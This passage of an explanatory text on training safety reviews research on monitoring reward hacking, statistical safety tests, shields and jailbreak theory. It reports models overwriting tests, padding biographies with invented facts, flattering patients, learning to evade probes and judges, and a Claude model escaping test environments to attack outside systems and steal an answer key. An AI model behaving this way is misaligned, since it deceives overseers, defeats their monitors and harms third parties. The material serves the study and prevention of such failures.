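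| Medical advice | 1 for agreeing with a doctor's answer | Agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion earns 0.5 |
| Short biographies | Points for correctness, detail and quality | Detail counts double, so invented facts pay |

Each version of the experiment had ten runs, each with the training data in a different order. On the standard programming problems, the model learned to cheat in every unmonitored run. It found the loopholes without hints or earlier training in cheating. All the runs used a weak KL penalty (β = 0.001), which did not prevent the cheating.

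The probe was trained on data unrelated to the tasks, such as examples of deception. The judge was a much larger model, Qwen3 235B, which received a general description of cheating but not of the loophole. Before training, on programming answers set aside for testing, the probe was right about 76% of the time and the judge 86%.

In the basic set-up, an answer lost 3 points if the monitor flagged it. The model still ended up cheating in most runs. Programming performance, measured with the loophole closed, ended slightly below its starting level with the probe and slightly above it with the judge. Both results were well below the level the model reached when it trained without a loophole.

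### Why random errors do less harm

Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the correct labels. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy matched or beat real monitors of equal or higher accuracy at preventing cheating and preserving performance.

Suppose a monitor has 90% accuracy and its errors are random. A cheating answer earns 3.5 points and loses 3 points 90% of the time, so it averages 0.8. At the point where cheating usually began to rise sharply, an honest attempt succeeded about 35% of the time, so it averaged 0.35 × 3 + 0.5 = 1.55, minus 0.3 for false alarms, or 1.25. The model therefore scores higher by trying to solve the problem. It cannot improve its odds by cheating differently, because random errors make every kind of cheating equally likely to be caught.

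A real monitor could also have 90% accuracy because it always catches nine kinds of cheating and always misses a tenth kind. The missed kind earns the full 3.5, so training will favour it, as it favoured reversing across the walkway. The average accuracy is still 90%, but only for a mix of answers that the model soon stops giving.

This calculation is only part of the explanation. With a random monitor that is 70% accurate, cheating would be worth more than an honest attempt (1.40 versus 0.65), yet that monitor still did at least as well as the real ones. Designers could not use a simulated monitor in practice because it needs the correct labels.

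### How detection got worse

The real monitors became less accurate during training because the model learned to escape detection. In three of the runs with the judge, its accuracy fell by 43%. Wong and colleagues gave the same answers to three other judges that had not been used in training, and those judges' accuracy fell by 30–34%. So a second judge may not give an independent check on a model trained against the first.

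A judge's accuracy before training was a poor guide to which judge to use. Four judges performed similarly on the initial test, but the more capable ones generally lost less accuracy during training. The model solved 19.4% of problems after training with the strongest judge, GLM 5.1, and 12.7% with Qwen3 235B. Letting the judges reason before answering helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 worse.

A probe can also get worse at detecting cheating while the model behaves well. In one run with a very sensitive probe, the model never started cheating, but the probe went from catching 89% of known examples of cheating before the run to catching 48% afterwards. The model's answers alone would not have revealed this decline, and the run would have seemed a complete success.

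A probe trained on cheating from three earlier runs on the same task prevented cheating completely when the researchers repeated those runs. It also suppressed cheating in new runs, but the model still learned to evade it. Repeating a full training run just to build a better probe would usually be impractical.

### How strongly to penalise

A heavier penalty makes cheating less attractive, but it also makes the monitor's verdict a larger part of the reward. Wong and colleagues tried penalties of half, equal to and twice the 3 points for a correct answer. With a random monitor of 90% accuracy, their calculation gives the middle row below, and the other rows follow in the same way:

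| Penalty | Average reward for cheating | Average reward for an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.15 | 1.40 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 6 | −1.90 | 0.95 |

In the experiments with real monitors, weak penalties also failed to stop cheating. The model didn't need to evade the monitor because cheating was still rewarded even when it was caught. As the monitor's share of the reward grew, cheating became less common (correlation −0.65), but the model also became more likely to evade the probe (a weaker correlation, of magnitude 0.24).

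When the penalty was very strong, up to 6 points in proportion to the probe's score, 40% of runs collapsed and the model gave worthless answers that the probe did not flag. Code that compiles but makes no attempt at the problem earns 0.5. If the monitor wrongly flags more than about 18% of honest attempts, a penalty of 6 makes such code worth more than trying. As with the parked robot, the agent can do better by not attempting the task, but here the reason is that the monitor's false alarms make honest work too risky.

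The form of the penalty also mattered. A proportional penalty gives the model the most information about the monitor, because every small change in the score changes the reward. A flat penalty for scores above a threshold gives less, and dropping flagged answers from training, which Wong and colleagues call screening, gives the least.

With the probe, screening stopped the model from changing in ways that made the probe less accurate, but the model still learned to cheat, using answers the probe would have missed from the start. With the judge, screening brought no benefit.

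Screening failed in four of ten runs even when Wong and colleagues used the correct labels. They counted an answer as cheating only if it overwrote the tests and did not solve the problem. Answers that overwrote the tests but also solved the problem stayed in training and earned the full reward, so the model kept learning to overwrite tests. As with the invalid tool calls at Cursor, leaving answers out of training did nothing to discourage the behaviour.

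### Easier problems

Making the programming problems easier also reduced cheating. The original model solved 20% of the standard set and 49% of an easier set. Without a monitor, it learned to cheat in every run on the standard set and in 60% of runs on the easier set. When it did learn to cheat on the easier set, it took about 70 more training updates on average. Training for twice as long barely changed the results, so too little training does not explain the lower rate of cheating on the easier set.

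Training scores each answer against the others in its group, which suggests why. Suppose one of 16 answers to a problem cheats:

| Correct answers among the other 15 | Scaled score for cheating |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 0.9 |

When the model cannot solve a problem, cheating earns more reward than its other attempts, so training reinforces the cheating strongly. On an easier problem, cheating earns no more than a correct answer, and training reinforces both. Designers can therefore use easier problems to reduce cheating without having to detect it, but they still need hard problems to teach the model anything difficult.

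### What the improved monitors achieved

Wong and colleagues applied these lessons to the medical and biography tasks. They made the monitors more sensitive, replaced some hard examples with easier ones, and either used a stronger judge or screened with the probe.

In the medical task, the basic probe had not reduced sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion. Compared with no monitor, the improved probe lowered the sycophancy rate by 22.4 percentage points and the improved judge lowered it by 23.2, both to the level of a model trained without the loophole. Medical accuracy fell by 1.2 points with the probe and did not fall with the judge.

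On test data, the improved medical probe caught 75% of sycophantic answers but also wrongly flagged 48% of the others. Dropping nearly half of the acceptable answers did little harm to training, which is a good argument for using sensitive monitors when enforcement means screening out flagged answers.

In the biography task, the judge reduced hallucination (invented facts) by 86.2 points and the probe reduced it by 9. In the table, correctness is the share of stated facts that a Wikipedia extract supported, and all scores run from 0 to 1.

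| Biography training | Detail | Correctness | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| No loophole | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Loophole, no monitor | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Loophole, improved probe | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| Loophole, improved judge | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

Monitoring with the improved judge stopped the model from padding its biographies with invented details, but the model was still less accurate than the one trained on a reward without the loophole.

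Wong and colleagues caution that no method fully prevented cheating without reducing performance somewhat, though the medical judge came closest, and that monitoring cannot replace careful task design. They also tested only one small model and knew each loophole in advance. In ordinary training, designers may not know what kind of cheating to look for, and larger models may find more sophisticated ways to avoid detection.

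### Experience with production models

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, met similar problems on a much larger scale. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) reports that the company discarded three days of training for Claude Mythos Preview in February. The model had been piling on disclaimers and caveats to game a reward meant to encourage honesty. It had also started to address notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that did not mention one.

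Code cannot easily check whether an answer is honest, so this reward was presumably a learned score. Honest answers often include caveats, but a model can add caveats to any answer without becoming more honest. Anthropic went back to a version of the model saved before it learned these habits, then changed the training tasks so that it would not learn them again. This worked because the engineers noticed the problem within days and had kept an earlier version.

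By the spring, Anthropic's engineers were creating training tasks faster than the company could check them. In April, it stopped all changes to the tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. Automated monitors had already caught some of the flawed tasks, but human reviewers had dismissed the warnings as false alarms, so even an accurate monitor may fail if its users don't trust it.

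The company also found that it had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning in some runs. It tries to avoid this because such training could teach a model to hide its real reasoning, which would make the written reasoning less useful for detecting misconduct.

Anthropic built a classifier in the summer to detect attempts to break out of a test environment, after Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. During tests, the classifier blocks the attempt, ends the task and alerts a person. The company modified it for use in training to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. The post does not explain the modification, but Wong and colleagues' results show why one would be necessary. If a flag lowers the reward, training favours anything that prevents the flag, including changes that leave the behaviour unchanged.

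Reward hacking can also affect how a model behaves outside the tasks where it learned to cheat. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes a large Claude model that Anthropic deliberately trained on 80 production tasks with known loopholes. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems to steal an answer key. The version from before this training never did so. The trained model appeared to behave well when there was no obvious grader to satisfy, so ordinary behaviour tests would probably have missed the problem.

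An earlier Anthropic study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025), suggests that penalising the cheating can prevent this spread. When a model learned to cheat on programming tasks, its scores on tests of misalignment rose, but they did not rise in a baseline run that penalised cheating. The researchers had primed the model to use hacks they already knew about, which probably made the cheating easier to detect than it would be in ordinary training.

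In its later assessment of the security incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its checks before release had not revealed how severe the misalignment was. It added that monitoring training and reducing reward hacking become harder as models advance.

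## What can statistical tests guarantee about unwanted behaviour?

The level of unwanted behaviour that designers measure during training is a poor guide to how a policy will behave, because training selected the policy partly for doing well on that measurement. Designers can get a fairer estimate by testing the finished policy on data held back from training, and then use the policy only if it passes.

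Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, built a general framework on this idea. The user supplies a measure of unwanted behaviour, g, which is above 0 when a policy is unacceptable, and a tolerated failure probability, δ. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, if it satisfies

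Pr(g(policy it returns) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

For the warehouse robot, g could be the average number of crossings per delivery minus 0.05, with δ set at 5%. If the designers then repeated the whole process many times with fresh data, at most 5% of the repetitions would return a policy that averages more than 0.05 crossings per delivery. A policy that meets the requirement may still average one crossing every 20 deliveries.

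A typical Seldonian algorithm has three steps:

1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use the first part to train a candidate policy that should earn a high reward and is likely to pass the test.
3. Use the second part to calculate an upper bound on g for the candidate. If the bound is at most 0, return the candidate. Otherwise, return "no solution found".

The third step can fail because the candidate is unacceptable or because there is too little data to show that it is acceptable. In either case, the designers can keep their existing policy. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the paper, states that in general nobody can guarantee that a machine-learning system will never behave badly, so it aims for a high probability that the system will not.

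Testing several candidate policies on the same data weakens the guarantee. If 20 unacceptable policies each have a 5% chance of passing, and their results are independent, at least one will pass 64% of the time. Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues (2025) correct for this in *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork*, which considers robots that work alongside unfamiliar ones, for example in a warehouse. They divide δ by the number of candidates, so each of the 20 would have at most a 0.25% chance of passing, and the chance that any of them passes would stay within 5%. Designers who retrain after a failed test need a similar correction, or fresh test data.

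Thomas and colleagues tried their framework on a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. The policy decided how much insulin to inject before each meal, and too much insulin can lower blood sugar dangerously. They compared a Seldonian algorithm with a similar one that had no safety test but whose reward included a hand-written penalty for low blood sugar.

Over 200 trials, the algorithm with only the penalty often returned policies that made low blood sugar more common. The Seldonian algorithm never did, and it could improve on the original treatment with one to five months of data. The penalty-only algorithm always returned the policy that looked best in the data, even when there was too little data to tell which policy was best, so the size of the penalty may not have been the problem.

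### Working through a test

Suppose the designers run a candidate 1,000 times on held-out data and record a cost for each run, with an average of 0 as the limit. Student's t-test, a standard statistical method, gives an upper bound of

average cost + 1.646 × standard deviation / √1000,

where 1.646 is the multiplier for 95% confidence with 1,000 samples. If the standard deviation is 0.9, the margin added to the average is 0.047. A candidate with an average of −0.05 has an upper bound of about −0.003 and passes. One with an average of −0.04 has an upper bound of about +0.007 and fails, although it may well be acceptable. With the same average and spread, about 1,400 samples would have been enough for it to pass.

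The measured average varies from one test to the next, so a policy's chance of passing depends on how far its true average is from the limit:

| True average cost | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| +0.02 (unacceptable) | 1% |
| 0 (exactly at the limit) | 5% |
| −0.05 | 54% |
| −0.10 | 97% |

The test rarely passes an unacceptable policy, but it fails many policies that only just meet the limit. Training therefore has to aim for less unwanted behaviour than the limit allows.

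### Applying the test to a learned cost

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (June 2025) applies this approach to language models. Its method, HC-RLHF, learns a separate reward and cost from human comparisons, as Safe RLHF does. A multiplier then enforces a deliberately pessimistic limit during training:

average cost + K × standard deviation ≤ limit.

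K is four times the t-test's multiplier for one training batch, plus twice its multiplier for the test set, each divided by the square root of the number of samples. With batches of 64 answers and the numbers from the example, training would require an average cost of about −0.84, and a model that achieved this would be almost certain to pass.

After training, the model answers held-out prompts, and the answers are scored with the learned cost. The algorithm releases the model only if the upper bound on its average cost is at or below the limit. The researchers prove that the probability of releasing a model whose true average cost is over the limit is at most δ. Such a model can pass only if the upper bound is below its true average cost, which happens with probability at most δ when the bound is valid.

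Under the theorem, "no solution found" counts as a safe result. If a company responds to a failed test by releasing the model it started with, the theorem guarantees nothing about that model.

The researchers trained Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B. According to the learned cost, 97–99% of the HC-RLHF models' answers were safe. GPT-4 compared answers from the HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF versions of the Llama model on 100 new prompts. It rated HC-RLHF's answer more helpful on 55 prompts and Safe RLHF's on 30. For harmlessness, the figures were 46 and 29, a difference that chance could explain.

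To check the guarantee, the researchers repeated the process 30 times with the smallest model and a δ of 10%. No repetition released an unsafe model, as measured by the learned cost on a large separate dataset. If the repetitions were independent, zero failures in 30 gives a 95% upper bound of 9.5% on the failure rate, just within the 10% that the guarantee allows. But every candidate was safe and passed, so the test never had to reject one, and the experiment supports the pessimistic training more than the test.

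In a second experiment, the researchers tried five limits on the Llama model, from 0 down to −12, with one run each. Safe RLHF met the limits of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12, while HC-RLHF met all five. However, HC-RLHF fits its cost only to comparisons, without the safety labels that set the zero point in Safe RLHF, so none of these limits corresponds to a definite level of harm.

### When the t-test's assumption fails

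The proof assumes that the average cost in the test follows a bell curve. This is usually a good approximation with many samples, but it can fail badly when a few answers have enormous costs.

Suppose ordinary answers have an average cost of −0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.9, as before, but one answer in 10,000 has a cost of 1,000. The true average is then +0.05, which is unacceptable. A sample of 1,000 answers has a 90% chance of containing none of the disastrous ones, and without them the model passes about half the time. Its overall chance of passing is therefore about 49%, although the test was supposed to limit it to 5%.

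HC-RLHF with a t-test is what Thomas and colleagues call quasi-Seldonian, meaning that it relies on reasonable but false assumptions such as this one. The researchers also describe a version that uses Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't assume a bell curve but requires a known minimum and maximum cost. If costs range from −3 to 3, the margin for 1,000 samples is 0.23 instead of 0.047, so a model needs a much lower average cost to pass.

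### From a passed test to safe behaviour

Even if every assumption holds, a bound on average learned cost is much weaker than a guarantee that the agent will not cause harm.

The bound applies to the learned cost, which may differ from the harm people care about. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF's cost depends too much on alarming words and too little on what an answer means. It trains a cost on safe/unsafe labels and reports about 92% agreement with human safety judgements. If the cost is wrong on 8% of a model's answers and flags 1% of them, up to 9% could be harmful. Training against the cost may also increase the disagreement, and Fluri and colleagues' theorem shows how small a cost's error must be to rule out serious problems.

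Testing on held-out prompts cannot reveal this problem, because the same learned cost scores the answers in both training and testing. If the cost rates a certain kind of harmful answer as safe, more test prompts will only make the designers more confident in a wrong estimate. If people rated the held-out answers instead, the t-test would work the same way and the bound would apply to human judgements.

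The bound also covers only the average cost, so very safe answers can offset dangerous ones. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) try to control the whole distribution of costs. Ideally, the new model would exceed any given cost no more often than a reference model does. For example, if 5% of the reference model's answers had a cost above 3, at most 5% of the new model's answers would.

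In practice, Chittepu and colleagues' method enforces a weaker requirement. It sorts each model's costs from lowest to highest, compares the two lists position by position, and requires the improvements to add up to a set amount. Positions where the new model is worse count as zero. A model could lower the cost by 1 across the mildest 99% of answers, raise it by 50 for the worst 1%, and still be credited with an improvement of 0.99. They acknowledge that the total does not prove the new model is better at every level, and they also offer a version that gives more weight to the highest costs. In their experiments, the method produced less harmful answers than Safe RLHF, including on a separate set of test prompts, and was about as helpful.

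Finally, the bound applies only to prompts like those in the test. The HC-RLHF researchers assume that prompts come from the same distribution before and after release, and they warn that users may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection.

The policy itself can also change the data, and designers can correct for that. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use records of a policy known to be safe to decide how far a new one may depart from it. Suppose the old warehouse policy took a tight corner on 20 of 1,000 deliveries and hit a shelf on two of them. A new policy would take that corner on half of all deliveries, 25 times as often. Counting each recorded collision 25 times gives an estimated collision rate of 5%. If the designers tolerate only 1%, they can let the new policy take the corner five times as often as the old one, or on 10% of deliveries.

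This leaves out a margin that Prinster and colleagues add for limited data. They prove that, under certain stability conditions, the expected loss stays within the chosen tolerance even if more cautious settings don't always reduce the loss. The correction works because designers know exactly how the new policy's choices differ from the old one's, but it does not cover changes in the warehouse itself.

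### If the cost is hand-written

A hand-written cost removes some of this uncertainty. If it records whether the robot entered the mapped walkway, the test directly bounds how often that happens. The bound doesn't depend on a neural network judging crossings correctly, and the meaning of a cost of 0 is clear.

The rule can still miss harm, for example when the map is out of date. Thomas and colleagues state that their framework does not address unwanted behaviour that the user never considered. The bound also applies only to the average over the tested conditions, so crossings could still be frequent at the shift change, and the bound could fail when a new season brings more people into the warehouse.

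### Events too rare to appear in the test

Designers may want an upper bound on how often a serious event happens, even if it never occurs in testing. If the event has probability p on each trial, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper confidence bound of roughly 3/n.

| Trials with no violations | 95% upper bound on the rate | Violations this allows in a million uses |
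|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Observing no violations in 3,000 trials is therefore compatible with a rate of 1,000 violations in a million uses. The true rate may be much lower, but the test cannot show that. A policy that violates the rule once in 10,000 uses has a 74% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a violation. If the designers see one violation in 3,000 trials, the upper bound rises to about 0.16%.

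*SMC-ES* (2026) uses a guarantee of this kind to design control policies. The probability that a policy breaks a safety constraint or earns less than a stated minimum reward is at most ε, with a chosen level of confidence. This bound suits rare events better than a limit on average cost because each violation counts as a failure, however well the policy does elsewhere. A simulator can make millions of trials practical, but the bound then applies only to the simulated world.

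The trials must also be independent. Suppose the designers run 100 scenarios 30 times each, and the robot either always or never breaks the rule in a given scenario. The 3,000 results then count as only 100 independent trials, so the upper bound is about 3% instead of 0.1%.

The bound also depends on how reliably the monitor detects violations. If it misses half of them at random, 3,000 trials without an alarm give an upper bound of 0.2%. If it always misses one kind, as the warehouse score missed reverse crossings, the absence of alarms gives no bound on how often that kind occurs.

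### Convergence bounds for learning from feedback

The tests described so far evaluate one finished policy. A convergence bound describes how close a training algorithm will get to its goal if it runs for long enough. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Kline and Wei, 2026) proves such bounds for two algorithms that learn both helpfulness and harmlessness from human feedback.

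Neither algorithm trains a separate reward or cost function. In each round, several people compare trajectories for helpfulness and for harmlessness, and judge whether individual trajectories are harmless. Each algorithm converts the share of votes into a difference in score, for example with the Bradley–Terry formula, and uses these differences to update the policy and a multiplier.

For the first algorithm, the average loss of reward compared with the best permitted policy is at most a constant times

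1/√T + L√(log M / M) + γᴴ/(1 − γ),

and the average shortfall in harmlessness has a bound of the same form. T is the number of training rounds, M is the number of people who answer each question, and H is the length of the trajectories they see. L measures how much an error in the vote can distort the score, and γ is the factor by which each later step counts for less.

Each term in the bound can be reduced in a different way. Going from 100 rounds to 10,000 reduces the first term from 0.1 to 0.01. Going from 16 people per question to 256 reduces √(log M / M) from 0.42 to 0.15. With γ = 0.9 and trajectories of 80 steps, the last term is only 0.002. These figures show how quickly the bound shrinks, but designers cannot calculate a limit on harm from them without knowing the constant.

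The proof makes several assumptions:

- People's votes follow a known formula that links them to differences in score.
- Some policy exceeds the safety requirement by a definite margin.
- The environment has a finite number of states and actions, and the policy can represent any way of choosing between them.
- Trajectories can start from any state, which usually requires a simulator.

The first algorithm also needs many judgements, because people must assess every action in every state. Liu and colleagues tested it with 10 states and four actions, which makes 40 combinations. If 64 people answer two questions about each combination, one round takes at least 5,120 answers. In the experiment, a program simulated the answers, and using more than 64 simulated people made little difference.

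The second algorithm compares the current policy with a slightly altered one, so it can use far fewer judgements per round. The first term of its bound shrinks more slowly, as 1/T^(1/4), so reducing that term to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many rounds instead of 100 times as many. Its bounds also get worse as the number of states and actions grows.

Both safety bounds apply to an average over all training rounds, so very safe rounds can offset unsafe ones. The warehouse robot whose policy switched between always crossing and never crossing also met its limit only on average. Designers who want to use the policy from the last round still have to test it.

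### Behaviour that training makes rare

A test on ordinary prompts can show that a language model rarely misbehaves, but someone may deliberately search for prompts that make it misbehave. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) prove in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under their assumptions, if training makes a behaviour rare without removing it, some prompt can still trigger it.

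A language model can be described as a mixture of a well-behaved component and a badly behaved one. Training may give the badly behaved component a tiny share. But the model's output depends on the text so far, and text that fits this component much better than the other increases its share. With enough such text, the badly behaved component dominates. The length required grows only with the logarithm of the behaviour's rarity, so making the behaviour 1,000 times rarer adds a fixed amount to the length.

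The theorem is compatible with a good test result. A model could misbehave on fewer than 0.1% of prompts drawn at random from ordinary use, which are the prompts the statistical bound covers, and still almost always misbehave on a prompt written to make it do so, which is the case the theorem concerns.

The theorem depends on four main assumptions:

- Every sentence has a true score for the behaviour in question.
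- The model really does divide into two such components, and the bad one stays bad whatever the prompt.
- The components remain different enough that each further sentence can help to tell them apart.
- The model's weights stay fixed after training, and the prompt can be as long as necessary.

For a prompt to elicit bad behaviour, the behaviour must therefore belong to a component that the prompt can strengthen. A small probability of producing a bad sentence is not enough. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot extract such components from a real model, so their experiments used specially trained models as stand-ins. The results were consistent with the theory. The authors also note that real behaviour is harder to score than they assume, and that the theorem covers only the next sentence, not a long answer.

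They conjecture that RLHF may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to distinguish from good behaviour, which would shorten the prompt required. They found some early signs of this.

The theorem's assumptions also suggest some defences. Limiting prompt length could help, because the prompt needed to elicit the behaviour gets longer as the behaviour gets rarer, although the prompts in the experiments were only a few sentences long. The conference slides for *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* suggest that altering the model while it is in use might overcome the weakness, since the theorem assumes a fixed model. Wolf and colleagues also prove that choosing the best of several answers is not a sufficient defence, because all of them may be bad. That result does not cover a separate filter that can withhold every answer.

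## When can an unwanted action be ruled out entirely?

A penalty makes an action less rewarding, but the agent can still take it. Many training algorithms also make the agent act at random on a small share of steps so that it keeps trying new things. Suppose the warehouse robot chooses one of four moves at random on 5% of its steps. When it drives along the edge of the walkway, one of those moves leads onto the walkway, so it will enter by accident an average of 1.25 times per 100 steps. This average is the same for any size of penalty, whether it comes from a written rule or a learned score, because the robot makes random moves without regard to reward.

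Designers can switch off the random moves after training, but the policy may still choose badly in an unfamiliar situation. To make an action impossible, they have to remove it from the robot's choices. Li and Shi's rule engine penalises a forbidden action after the agent has taken it, whereas a shield blocks the action beforehand. If the robot needs time to stop, the shield has to act while the robot can still avoid entering the walkway.

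### Building a shield

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) show in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* how to compute when a shield must act. Their method has four steps, applied here to an aisle that leads straight to the walkway.

First, the designers write the rule: the robot must never enter the walkway.

Second, they model the possible moves. They divide the aisle into squares and measure speed in squares per step. At each step the robot can speed up by 1 (to a maximum of 3), keep its speed or brake, and then it moves forward at the new speed. Braking lowers the speed by 2 on a dry floor but only by 1 on a wet one, and the robot cannot detect which floor it is on. The model can be rough, but it must include everything that could happen in reality.

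Third, an algorithm finds the states from which the robot can always keep the rule. It starts by ruling out the states in which every choice could put the robot on the walkway at the next step. It then rules out any state in which every choice could lead to one already ruled out, and repeats this until it finds no more. The calculation assumes the worst case, as if an opponent chose whether the floor was wet.

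| Distance to the walkway | Stopped | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 square | safe | safe | listed in round 1 | listed in round 1 |
| 2 squares | safe | safe | safe | listed in round 1 |
| 3 squares | safe | safe | safe | listed in round 2 |
| 4 or more | safe | safe | safe | safe |

If the robot brakes on a wet floor when it is three squares away at speed 3, it ends up one square away at speed 2. It cannot be sure of stopping from there, so the algorithm adds the state "three squares away at speed 3" in round 2 and adds no states in round 3.

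Fourth, the shield blocks any action that could take the robot out of the safe states. Suppose the robot is four squares away at speed 2. Speeding up would leave it one square away at speed 3, so the shield blocks that but lets the robot keep its speed or brake.

Every safe state has at least one action that can lead only to safe states, and the shield permits only such actions. A robot that starts in a safe state therefore stays in safe states and always has a permitted action. Unlike a statistical bound, this guarantee covers every possible run and does not depend on the policy, so an untrained robot is as safe as a trained one. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the model, taking it would create a risk that no later action could remove.

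Rules can also refer to time. In one example, an agent controls the valve that fills a 100-litre tank. The tank must not overflow, and each time the valve opens it must stay open for at least three seconds. Water can flow in at 2 litres per second, so opening the valve could add 6 litres before the agent can close it. A shield that enforces these rules therefore stops the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

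### Training with a shield

A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can check the agent's choice and replace it if it is unsafe. Replacement also works with a policy that is already trained. If replacement is used during training, the designer must decide what the agent should learn when it proposes one action and the shield carries out another.

Alshiekh and colleagues consider two ways to reward an agent when the shield replaces its unsafe action. The agent can receive a penalty for the action it proposed, or it can receive whatever reward the replacement earned. The second option does not discourage unsafe proposals, since the shield always replaces them with safe actions. Even with the penalty, the final policy may still propose some unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training in both cases.

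In the experiments, shielded agents never broke the rules and usually learned faster. On a 9-by-9 grid with walls and bombs, computing the shield took two seconds. The shielded agent reached the highest reward, but an unshielded agent with a large penalty for unsafe moves did not. In a driving task, the unshielded car was still hitting walls at the end of training.

Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024) warn in their review, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, that a restrictive shield can keep an agent from exploring enough to find the best policy. They also note that current methods can handle models with billions of states, but real applications may need far larger ones.

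### What the guarantee rests on

The proof that the warehouse shield rules out an unwanted action holds only if the rule, the model and the sensors are right and the robot always has a safe action.

Suppose the designers forget about wet floors and assume that braking always lowers the speed by 2. The algorithm then lists only one dangerous state, one square from the walkway at speed 3. From five squares away at speed 2, the shield lets the robot speed up, which takes it to two squares away at speed 3. If the floor is wet, braking lowers its speed only to 2, and it rolls onto the walkway. The proof is still valid, but it applies only to dry floors.

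If something happens that the model rules out, Alshiekh and colleagues' construction treats the agent as having already won, and the shield permits every action from then on. In practice, designers would want a fallback. Koenighofer and colleagues suggest a fixed response such as braking, or allowing only the least dangerous action.

A sensor error can be just as serious. Suppose the robot is three squares away at speed 3, but its sensors report four squares. The shield treats this as safe, although the robot may already be unable to stop. Designers can allow for the error by requiring an action to be safe from every square the robot might be in, but this makes the robot more cautious.

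Sometimes no safe action exists. If a robot must never touch a person, but people can walk into it while it is parked, then no state is safe and the designers cannot compute a shield. They would have to weaken the rule, for example to say that the robot must never be moving when it touches someone.

Shields can also accept a small risk. Koenighofer and colleagues describe shields that allow an action if the chance of breaking the rule within a set number of steps is below a threshold, assuming the agent acts as cautiously as possible afterwards. They tested this on a simulated delivery drone that the wind could push off course. With thresholds of 3% and 5%, the drone learned faster and earned more reward than it did with no shield or with a shield that allowed no risk.

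However, the threshold does not limit the total risk, because the shield applies it to each step separately. If the robot takes 20 actions that each carry a 5% risk, a 5% threshold permits all of them, but the chance of at least one violation is 64%.

### Restricting a robot arm's movements

The drone and warehouse examples use a short list of actions. *Learning Robot Trajectories subject to Kinematic Joint Constraints* (Kiemel and Kröger, 2021) instead restricts a continuous range of actions. It trains a simulated seven-joint robot arm to move as fast as possible without exceeding limits on each joint's position, speed, acceleration and jerk (how quickly the acceleration changes).

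At every decision, a formula calculates the lowest and highest acceleration that each joint can safely have next. Like the shield, it checks that a permitted acceleration will still exist at every later step. The policy then outputs a number m between −1 and 1, which sets the acceleration to

lowest + (1 + m)/2 × (highest − lowest).

If the safe range runs from −2 to 4, an output of 0 gives an acceleration of 1 and an output of 1 gives 4. No output can give an unsafe acceleration such as 5.

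Kiemel and Kröger compared this with two penalties. The hard penalty set the reward to zero whenever a joint exceeded a position or speed limit. The soft penalty reduced the reward gradually once a joint passed half of either limit. They tested each trained policy on 1,000 five-second movements at two decision rates. The best possible average speed was 0.92 at both rates.

| Decisions per second | Method | Average speed | Movements that broke a limit |
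|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | Restricted actions | 0.91 | 0% |
| 240 | Soft penalty | 0.51 | 8.0% |
| 240 | Hard penalty | 0.71 | 52.7% |
| 20 | Restricted actions | 0.88 | 0% |
| 20 | Soft penalty | 0.44 | 1.2% |
| 20 | Hard penalty | 0.58 | 41.5% |

The restricted arm was both the safest and the fastest. With penalties, the arm had to learn to keep away from its limits, but the fastest movements go right up to them. With the hard penalty, it exceeded the speed limit by up to 69%.

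The task suits restricted actions particularly well, and the penalties could have been stronger. The hard penalty could only take away reward the arm would have earned, so a large negative reward might have prevented more violations. The soft penalty discouraged speeds above half the limit in a task that rewarded speed.

The restricted arm needed about 49,000 practice movements when it made 240 decisions per second and 107,000 when it made 20. Kiemel and Kröger did not report how many the penalised arms needed, so the study cannot show which method takes less training. The formula takes only about a tenth of a millisecond per joint to run for each decision.

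The guarantee covers the accelerations that the program sends to the arm. A real arm follows them only approximately, and less closely when they change very often. The guarantee also does not cover collisions or motor torque, which Kiemel and Kröger addressed in later work.

### How large a penalty has to be

If designers cannot restrict the actions, they may want to know how large a penalty would make the best policy as safe as possible. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, derive an answer for tasks that end when the agent reaches either a goal or an unsafe state. The reward for an unsafe ending should be below the lowest ordinary reward and also below

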